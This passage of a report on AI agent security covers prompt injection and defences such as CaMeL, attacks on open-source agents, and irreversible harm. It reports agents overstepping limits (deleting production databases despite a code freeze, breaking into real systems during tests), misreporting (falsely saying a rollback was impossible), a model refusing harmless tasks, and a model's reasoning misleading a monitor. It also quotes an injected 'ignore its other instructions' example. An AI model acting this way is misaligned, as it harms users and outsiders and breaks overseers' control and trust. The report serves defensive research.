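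A server can also turn malicious after people have come to trust it. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked normally for 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. MCP's official registry lets the community moderate entries, but its designers postponed scanning servers' code to a later version.

Bucknall and colleagues fear that MCP could build up the kind of security deficit that took the internet decades to reduce. They say they have shown that the conditions for such a deficit exist, but not that the deficit itself does. Measurements by Zhou and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, but they come from a single study that didn't run the same tests on ordinary websites that use OAuth. MCP's maintainers have at least replaced a weak method much faster than Amazon did with its metadata service.

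### Baselines for agents

OWASP, whose Top Ten list became the baseline for web security, published a similar list for applications built on language models in August 2023. Prompt injection ranked first. In this attack, an AI system reads planted text, for instance in an email, and follows it as an instruction. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025, about a year after MCP came out.

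In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) judge that OWASP's work only partly covers systems with several agents and tools. They rate Cisco's own framework as complete in all seven of their categories, so the comparison partly promotes it. Still, OWASP's AI lists, like its early web list, name risks more than they specify which settings an administrator should check.

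More detailed guidance is coming, much of it from NIST. In 2025 NIST proposed sets of security controls for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggested a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. Later that month NIST launched an initiative to produce voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research on agent identity and security (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). On 9 November it released a draft guide to attacks on agents and ways to limit them, which is open for comment until 18 December (NIST bulletin, 2026).

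Some of the advice predates agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes people giving agents their own passwords and developers leaving long-lived keys in unprotected settings files. Cloud customers have had trouble with such keys for over a decade. The post attributes the return of these habits to pressure for quick results from AI spending.

Other organisations have moved faster than NIST. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, released the first version of *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March. In August Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies to isolate their agents, supervise them and tightly control their access, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Agents have had a baseline since December 2025 by the standard used for the web, which counted the 2003 OWASP list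 as the baseline. They probably don't have one yet by the stricter standard used for the cloud, which requires a detailed checklist that most of the industry accepts.

### The security market

Large security companies began buying AI security start-ups well before agents were mainstream:

| Date | Buyer | Company bought |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence |
| July 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI |
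| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea |

The six deals in 2025 took place within 56 days. Palo Alto Networks and Check Point bought the early cloud security companies in 2018, 12 years after the cloud launched, but this time they waited about two years.

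Some of the products scanned models for tampering or filtered what went in and out of them, while others found the AI tools that employees were using or watched agents' calls to MCP servers. Several were designed for chatbots, which can leak data but can't delete a database. Some investors conclude that the leading company in agent security may not exist yet, just as Wiz didn't exist for the cloud's first 14 years. They may be right about who will earn the money, but the controls themselves could spread sooner because customers of CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks can get them from a supplier they already use.

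### What companies say about their controls

In Zorz's survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35% claimed visibility without a full record of what their agents did. 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

The survey also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. A quarter chose an explicit list of what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control, even though most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself were among the most popular choices, but a list enforced from outside still works when the model doesn't follow its instructions. Zorz quotes an executive from Illumio, which sells tools for restricting access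 inside networks, who says companies plan to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio would gain if more companies tightened permissions, but cloud customers behaved in much the same way when they loosened access rules to get something working.

Other surveys ask about management more than about particular controls:

- Cisco surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering for its monitoring business, Splunk. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports that 38% of them had no clearly assigned responsibility for monitoring AI. While 85% thought it important to see when AI makes things up, 58% could monitor this effectively.
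- In the European survey commissioned by AWS, 24% of companies had a documented approach to using AI responsibly.
- In 2025 Cisco found that 29% of companies considered themselves fully equipped against threats to AI. Chang and colleagues cite this figure from Cisco's own research.

All three results come from companies that sell cloud services, monitoring or security. The respondents were also describing their own employers, and the gap between 84% and 49% shows how much the wording of a question matters. Datadog could check the settings of customers' cloud servers directly. The nearest equivalent for agents is the scan of MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, which covers only publicly reachable servers.

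Managers may not know about all their agents either, and an organisation can't audit agents it doesn't know about. AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations, some of which still put AI projects through reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. Markovic reports that when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. Software can search employees' computers for agents, but it misses some. The detector evaluated in *Detecting Shadow AI* reads settings files in a user's profile, so it overlooks MCP servers that a programmer has set up inside a single project.

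### Breaches that involve AI systems

Three quarters of the organisations in Zorz's survey had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. The question also covered near misses. About a quarter reported an agent connecting to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported an agent reaching data it shouldn't have seen or starting an action nobody had approved. Many of these cases wouldn't count as breaches under Verizon's stricter definition.

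Breach records are of little use for measuring how often agents cause breaches, because Verizon's main asset types include neither agents nor containers. IBM asked about AI directly in its 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, which covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure is based on only about 78 organisations. It also doesn't show whether better controls would have prevented the breaches, because organisations without an AI breach may have lacked the same controls. IBM's data ends in early 2025, so it predates most of the growth in agents.

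By early 2026, attackers had begun to cause serious harm by exploiting agents. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. These cases don't show how common such harm is.

### The milestones for agents

The table is current as of December 2026. It gives dates but no lags, because the date of mainstream adoption is still too uncertain to measure them from. The first dedicated control for prompt injection is the commercial filter, which was on sale by the time Cisco bought Robust Intelligence. The baseline for MCP servers is the protocol's specification.

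| Problem | Launch | Mainstream adoption | First serious harm | First dedicated control | Published baseline | Secure default | Majority coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2023 | About 2026 | By early 2026 | By 2024 | 2023 for language models; 2025 for agents | Not reached | Unknown |
| Intruders using remote MCP servers | 2024 | Unknown | Unclear; exposed records found in 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | Not reached, since authorisation is optional | By 2026 for any login or key (59%); not reached for OAuth (30%) |
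| Agents with too much access | 2023 | About 2026 | By 2026 | By 2026 | 2026 from industry; NIST's still in preparation | Not reached | Not shown; 49% of surveyed organisations could audit every action in 2026 |

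## Can the tools we already have secure AI agents?

The lag model describes how long people take to adopt a security control, assuming that a working one exists or will be built. That assumption mostly held for the earlier platforms. Prepared statements stop SQL injection wherever programmers use them properly, and Amazon's block on public access closes every storage bucket it covers. The assumption may not hold for prompt injection, because nobody has found a way to make a language model reliably ignore instructions in the text it reads.

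### Why prompt injection isn't SQL injection

Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to screen job applications. For each application, the software sends the model an instruction to score the CV against the job's requirements, followed by the CV. One applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV for the model to ignore its other instructions and approve the applicant for interview. The recruiter never sees the hidden instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

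David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. The two attacks look alike because both turn a stranger's text into a command. But a parameterised query (also called a prepared statement) sends the database the command and the stranger's text separately.

A language model receives the instruction and the CV together as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. Developers can put tags around the CV, or train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both make an attack less likely to work, but the tags are only more tokens, and the priority is only a tendency learned from examples. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. This is an expert's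 judgement about today's models, not a proven result.

A CV screener that falls for the trick produces one bad score, whereas an agent can misuse any tool it has. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. The post recommends that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading an email from a stranger would then have no more access than the stranger has. The NCSC gave similar advice in August 2026, to isolate agents and tightly control their access.

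### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many published defences looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some defend against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules. The defences included extra instructions, special training, text filters and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker.

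Most of the original tests used a fixed set of attacks, almost none of which succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues let the attacker revise each attempt based on the result of the last, success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, and some could see how suspicious a filter was of each attempt, which a real attacker usually can't. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences under more realistic conditions, where the attacker learned only whether an attempt had worked. Most of the defences still let attacks through or made the agent much less useful. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack on a small OpenAI model let through 28% of the adapted ones. Some defences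 that restrict the agent's actions held up, including one that limits which tools it may call.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked far more often when the user left the choice of action open, for instance by asking the agent to do whatever a message said. Such a request gives a defence little to check the agent's actions against.

Filters still have some value. Nasr and colleagues point out that they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

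### How often do attacks succeed on recent models?

Some developers publish injection results in a system card, the document that describes how they tested a model. The table shows results for three of Anthropic's models. The Claude Opus 4.6 results come from VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card. The others come from a summary by the digital agency Digital Applied (2026) of the June card for Claude Fable 5.

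| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted setting, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
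| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, against attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The same model could be safe in one setting and easy to attack in another. Repeated attempts also raised the attack success rate against the screen-based agent, from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% after 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the 78.6% rate suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

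Fable 5's rate is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's. If that rate is per attempt, roughly one attempt in 244 still succeeds, and planting text takes an attacker very little effort. Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with different safeguards, had the best result yet on an injection test by Gray Swan, an outside AI security company.

A newer comparison, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026), ran 949 test cases on each of five models from several developers, in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. With no added defence, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5, and 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, an older model. But the attacks didn't adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that larger tests with adaptive attackers have had some success against every leading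 model they covered.

A model can have a low attack success rate because it is bad at completing tasks in general. Only 2.1% of the attacks worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, compared with 24.6% on the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Flash Lite also completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks too.

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the text

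Even if nobody can make the model reliable, designers can limit what happens when an attack fools it. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague:

1. A planning model reads the request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to the colleague.
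2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. The software stores the summary where the planning model can't see it.
4. Each piece of data carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the software checks these records against the owner's rules. A rule might, for example, stop private notes from going to anyone without permission to read them.

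If someone has planted an instruction in the notes to email them to a stranger, it may cause the second model to write a misleading summary. But the program has no step that emails a stranger, and nothing in the notes can add one. CaMeL thus protects the agent's actions in much the same way that a parameterised query protects a database.

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the data from a database containing a planted instruction. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

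This repeats the old SQL mistake, and the remedy is similar. In the extended design, multi-CaMeL, agents send instructions and data to each other separately, and the software rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The table shows the share of 97 harmless tasks that each model completed, with the average rate of successful attacks in the last row. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, possibly because the test resembled an attack, so its figures cover only the 45 tasks without refusals.

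| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Successful attacks, average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The better models lost less performance, but the loss also depended on the type of task. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by eight percentage points and Fable 5's by more than 20.

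Most failures came from fixing the plan before the planning model had seen any tool results. An ordinary agent that needs another document halfway through a task can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the plan already allowed for it. Developers also have to describe in advance what each tool returns, so that the planning model can write its program without seeing the results.

These tests left out the rules in step 4, so they measured only the protection a fixed plan provides. The software can also miss some indirect ways untrusted text affects other data, so the real protection is weaker than designed.

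CaMeL is slow as well. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds with no defence. CaMeL also made the models process more than ten times as much text.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect this way because they normally look at the screen before each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model prepare for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for text-based tasks, and the agents kept at most 57% of the leading models' normal performance. Attackers could still mislead the agents within the plan. For example, if the plan includes closing cookie notices, a fake notice can send the agent to the wrong website.

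### Which older controls fit agents?

An operating system's kernel checks what each program requests, so the system doesn't rely on its users to behave well. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating the language model as an untrusted user and having the software around it check its requests, as a kernel would. The table builds on that comparison and adds identity and phrase filters.

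| Older control | Does it fit? | What agents need |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | A separate login for each agent, which its owner can cancel |
| Sandboxing | Yes | Limits on the files and programs the agent can reach |
| Network filtering | Yes | Limits that also cover email and messaging apps |
| Logs | Yes | Records that the agent can't edit or delete |
| Least privilege | With changes | Permissions that follow the task |
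| Isolation between programs | With changes | Separate working text for each tool and user |
| Marking memory as either data or code | Not inside the model | Outside software that tracks untrusted text |
| Lists of forbidden phrases | No | Attackers can always reword |

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. This is difficult with agents because the job can change from one request to the next. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can both read a confidential file and send data over the internet. The agent could leak the file, but permanently banning either action would also prevent useful work. The paper's system lets the agent send data until it opens a confidential file, then blocks outgoing connections. It also lets the agent use a password without seeing it.

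Isolation needs a bigger change. An operating system gives each program its own memory, but the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied put every tool's output into the same running text, so one bad result can influence every later step. Giving each tool only the text it needs would help, but it would also leave the model with less information.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer and accept add-ons from other developers. OpenClaw is the best known and has the most features. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, IronClaw is a rewrite designed with security as the priority, and Nanobot has a small codebase. The researchers tried each of 16 attacks up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once.

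| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

IronClaw did well partly because it has fewer features to attack. Nanobot stopped more attacks outright, but only after the researchers turned on its sandbox, which is off by default. Sandboxing clearly helped. Of the five attacks a sandbox should stop, all five worked on OpenClaw, one each on IronClaw and NemoClaw, and none on Nanobot.

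All four agents in the study revealed one user's data to another and sent messages to outsiders at an attacker's request. These results may not apply to coding agents such as Claude Code, which the study left out because their makers control them more tightly.

### Old permission failures or a new kind of flaw?

Most of these attacks succeeded because the agent had access it didn't need, or because nothing outside the model checked what it did. The same is true of many other agent failures, such as customer databases left online without a login and long-lived keys stored in unprotected files. Security teams have known how to prevent such failures for decades. Pirch and colleagues argue that, without any new research, agents would become safer if each adopted the protections the others already have.

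On that reading, the lag could be short, especially if agent makers turn the protections on by default. They have a reason to hurry. Bucknall and colleagues warn that people used to a cheap, insecure product may refuse to pay more for a secure one, even if they would have paid that price at the start.

On a less hopeful reading, adopting all these controls would still leave the central flaw in place. An agent with permission to send email can send the wrong email, and logins and logs don't prevent that. Resistance to injection also has to be measured again for every new model, and new models can arrive within months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the subject of its *System Card* (1 September 2026), about three months after Fable 5. Newer models aren't always better, either. On coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored higher than one earlier model but lower than another.

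Pirch and colleagues' results suggest how much changing the model matters. They ran the main test with an open model from the Qwen family, then repeated it on two of the agents with other models. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 16 to 5, but those on IronClaw fell only from 7 to 6. OpenClaw had few protections of its own, so its security depended heavily on the model. The 5 is a minimum because the researchers didn't adapt the attacks on OpenClaw to GPT-5.5.

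Both readings are right about part of the problem. Older controls can prevent many of the known failures and limit the damage from the rest, and the lag model makes sense for those controls. Designs such as CaMeL offer the strongest protection so far against injection itself, and replacing the model doesn't remove that protection, because ordinary software enforces the plan. But it suits tasks with predictable steps. People also want agents for open-ended work, where fixed plans fail most often and where Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed most easily. There is not yet a control for that work whose adoption anyone could time.

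## Does it matter that an agent's mistakes are harder to undo?

The damage done during a lag in security tooling depends partly on whether anyone can repair it. If an agent changes the wrong setting, its owner can change it back in a minute, but no backup can undo the harm if it emails a customer list to a stranger. If agents do more irreversible harm than older systems did, a short lag could be more damaging than the long ones of the past.

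### Three kinds of harm

Harm is reversible if somebody can undo it with almost no time or money, for instance by changing a setting back. It is recoverable if the repair takes significant time or money, such as restoring a database from last night's backup and re-entering the morning's orders. It is irreversible if nobody can fully repair it, as when data leaks, money goes to a thief or an agent damages a system that its owner cannot fix.

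The same mistake can be easy, slow or impossible to undo. A deleted file is easy to restore from the recycle bin, can take an afternoon to recover from a backup disk, and is gone for good if nobody kept a copy. But keeping copies does nothing to undo a leak. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for a full restoration: someone has a complete record of the earlier state, whoever makes the repair has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

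Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, 203 of which change something. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) instead collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The table sorts both sets of results into the three kinds.

| | Reversible | Recoverable at a cost | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that change something | 15% | 28% | 57% |
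| Reported file damage and leaks, where the outcome is known | 31% | 29% | 40% |

Both rows probably overstate irreversible harm. The tool ratings are drafts based on the worst a tool can do. When one of the paper's authors reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched, and in most of the mismatches the draft listed the tool's actions as harder to undo than the reviewer did. The reports come mainly from users with complaints, who rarely post about mistakes they fixed quickly, and some describe attacks that researchers only demonstrated.

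### Is irreversible harm new?

Nearly every breach in Verizon's reports since 2008 has been irreversible in the sense that somebody obtained data they shouldn't have. Capital One, for example, couldn't undo the theft of records by repairing its servers.

Permanent deletion isn't new either. On 17 June 2014, an attacker flooded the servers of Code Spaces, a seven-year-old company that stored programmers' code, according to Price's *Data protection company Code Spaces shutters after hackers destroy data*. The attacker also had access to the company's Amazon control panel and demanded a ransom. When staff changed the password, the attacker used backup logins to delete snapshots, storage buckets and virtual servers. eSecurity Planet quotes the company as saying that most of its data and offsite backups were "either partially or completely deleted". Code Spaces closed, and at least two game developers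 lost code, according to Game Developer's *Cloud source host Code Spaces hacked, developers lose code*.

A mistake can cause damage that is hard to undo even when no attacker is involved. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian investment fund. Copies in another Google region didn't help, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with a different company (The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024)).

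Unlike older software, an agent chooses its own commands, often with nobody watching, and it usually has permission to carry them out. A script can delete a database just as fast, but a person chose the command and could have read it first. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case from September 2026. At that speed, a person who notices after ten seconds has already lost more than 4,000 files.

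### What agents have deleted and what came back

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code. Although he had ordered a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) says Lemkin recovered the data manually, but he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked. Either way, he got it back because he didn't rely on the agent's claim. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

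On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder reported a 30-hour outage (Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*).

PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, published its own account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer. The token covered the whole account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the API, where deletion was immediate. Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters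 and recovered all the data. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

Other owners have had mixed luck:

- A Claude Code agent deleted the production database of the course provider DataTalks.Club while trying to remove duplicates it had created. Amazon restored the data within 24 hours, after the owner paid for faster support (TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).
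- In July 2026 an agent mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.
- In October an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before release, and months of work with it (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).
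- In November a law professor asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach, still had them (Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

In several of these cases, the data survived because somebody had a copy that the agent couldn't delete. A protected copy also saved the Australian fund. Code Spaces had none, because the intruder could apparently reach even its offsite backups. The owner of DataTalks.Club seems to have learned from this. He added backups in more places, daily tests that they could be restored, and protection against deletion, and changed nothing about the agent.

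### Four intrusions during tests

Deletions mostly hurt the people who chose to use the agent, but four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 hurt outsiders. In each, a Claude model broke into other organisations' real systems during a security exercise. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

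Anthropic's September assessment describes the damage. One model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database. A third broke into several accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. The fourth incident dates from January and came to light only in August.

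A company can replace stolen credentials and perhaps restore deleted records, but it can't make copied data secret again. The harm here was probably smaller than in an ordinary theft, since Anthropic has no interest in misusing the data and told the companies what had happened. But when Anthropic published its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted it.

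Speed wasn't the problem in these cases, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a person plenty of time to step in. In July Anthropic blamed the incidents mostly on the faulty test setup. By September it had concluded that the models had also pursued the task recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real.

The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour when Anthropic tested them later. A different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, missed the case with the malicious package because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

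### Approval before risky actions

A person who approves an agent's command often can't tell what it will do, which limits the most obvious remedy of making the agent stop and ask. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that approving a typed command doesn't reveal which files it will delete. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine command to build a program, which can also read the user's private login keys if one of the program's components is malicious.

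Frequent questions also wear people down. Zhong and colleagues write that users often approve everything blindly or turn the questions off, but they give no rate. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs from two research benchmarks and found that a cautious set of rules would have interrupted them with questions 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question.

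A tired user can approve damaging actions. A user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, chose "allow always" to get past a stuck installation, and the agent then deleted the user's home folders. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects this and 21 other public reports in which people used approval or interruption during real work. These controls rescued the run in seven cases and failed in nine.

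An agent can also lose an approval rule. A safety director at Meta told the agent OpenClaw to wait for approval before acting on her email, but it deleted messages without asking. She believes the instruction disappeared when the agent summarised a long conversation to save space. Zhong and colleagues found that instructions had dropped out of the agent's working text in 28 of the 290 reports they studied. Even a better model can't follow an instruction it no longer has, so software outside the model has to enforce the rule. That enforcement can still fail if the agent has too much access. Adversa AI, a security company, describes an agent that got past a two-person approval rule because it had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions.

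Another option is to have software refuse any action with no known way to undo it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a gate in *POLAR* and tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Weaker models often did better on airline tasks with the gate than without it, but the model that started with the highest airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 and also did worse in the other two settings. Customers sometimes ask for things that can't be undone, and a gate that always refuses can't help them. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

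### Staged changes, snapshots and undo

Staging moves the user's approval to the end of the task. The agent works on what looks like the real files, but the system stores the agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that does this. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can notice a mistake and undo it.

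In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden, destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the job, so the agent left them, but the user could still reject them before they became final. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

This is the most encouraging result so far, though it covers only files on one computer. Restoring a snapshot can't undo an upload. YoloFS can ask before an agent reads a sensitive file, but that brings back the difficulties with approval. Staging also relies on someone checking the changes carefully before accepting them. Delayed deletion, as at Railway, works only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed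 at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware.

Undo features have a poor public record. Hapuarachchi found 128 reports of recovery features in real use, across 38 coding agents and similar systems. Only 19 describe a full recovery, while 54 describe a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback worked fully in one case out of 15. These figures can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because most of the reports are complaints on software projects' public issue pages, where people have little reason to report that undo worked. But the reports do show how undo can go wrong. For example, one user reversed an agent's bad edit and lost their own unsaved work along with it.

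Waghmare and Sufi reproduced that problem in a small experiment. After an agent and then a colleague edited a file, the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit, which erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. Software that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in the four trials where they had edited different paragraphs. Where both had changed the same line, the software left the decision to a person.

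Agents also do damage while repairing their own mistakes. Suppose an agent writes a program to place three orders, and the program crashes after the first. If the agent corrects the program and runs it again from the start, the first order is placed twice. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs by ten models in simulated everyday apps. They estimate that 24.6% of recoveries from such half-finished programs did further harm. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, and the rest deleted user data or took a new, wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product.

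When an agent's action affects the outside world, the best available repair is usually a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund. Three of the 12 research systems that Hapuarachchi examined had tested such offsetting actions, but none of the 38 systems in practical use offered them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability it looked for, and that rollback of payments or deletions was even rarer.

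### When a short lag costs more than a long one

A simple model shows how the kind of harm can matter more than the length of the lag:

loss = systems exposed × incidents per system-year × years of lag × cost per incident

If the number of exposed systems stays constant, multiplying it by the years of lag gives the exposure gap. The cost per incident is an average over the three kinds of harm:

cost per incident = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃

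Here *p* is the share of incidents of each kind, and *c* is the cost of one incident of that kind. The numbers below are invented. Both platforms have 10,000 exposed systems, and each system has a 1% chance of an incident per year.

| | Long lag | Short lag |
|---|---|---|
| Years of lag | 12 | 3 |
| Incidents during the lag | 1,200 | 300 |
| Reversible, at $100 each | 80% | 50% |
| Recoverable, at $10,000 each | 19% | 40% |
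| Irreversible, at $200,000 each | 1% | 10% |
| Average cost per incident | $3,980 | $24,050 |
| Total loss | $4.8 million | $7.2 million |

The platform with the short lag has a quarter as many incidents as the other platform, but its total loss is 1.5 times as large. Security would have to catch up in about two years instead of three for the losses to match. If the platform with the short lag also spread faster and had twice as many exposed systems, its loss would double to $14.4 million.

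Judging by the model's results, limiting what agents can send, pay for or reveal would reduce losses more than improving undo features. If better undo features made half of the recoverable incidents on the short-lag platform reversible, the loss would fall by only 8%, because irreversible incidents account for most of it. Preventing half of the irreversible incidents would cut the loss by 42%.

The result could be quite different with real numbers. If the mix of reversible and irreversible harm were the same on both platforms, the longer lag would lead to four times as much harm. Nobody has measured that mix on older platforms well enough for a fair comparison, but they have had many irreversible data breaches, so the 1% in the table is probably too low.

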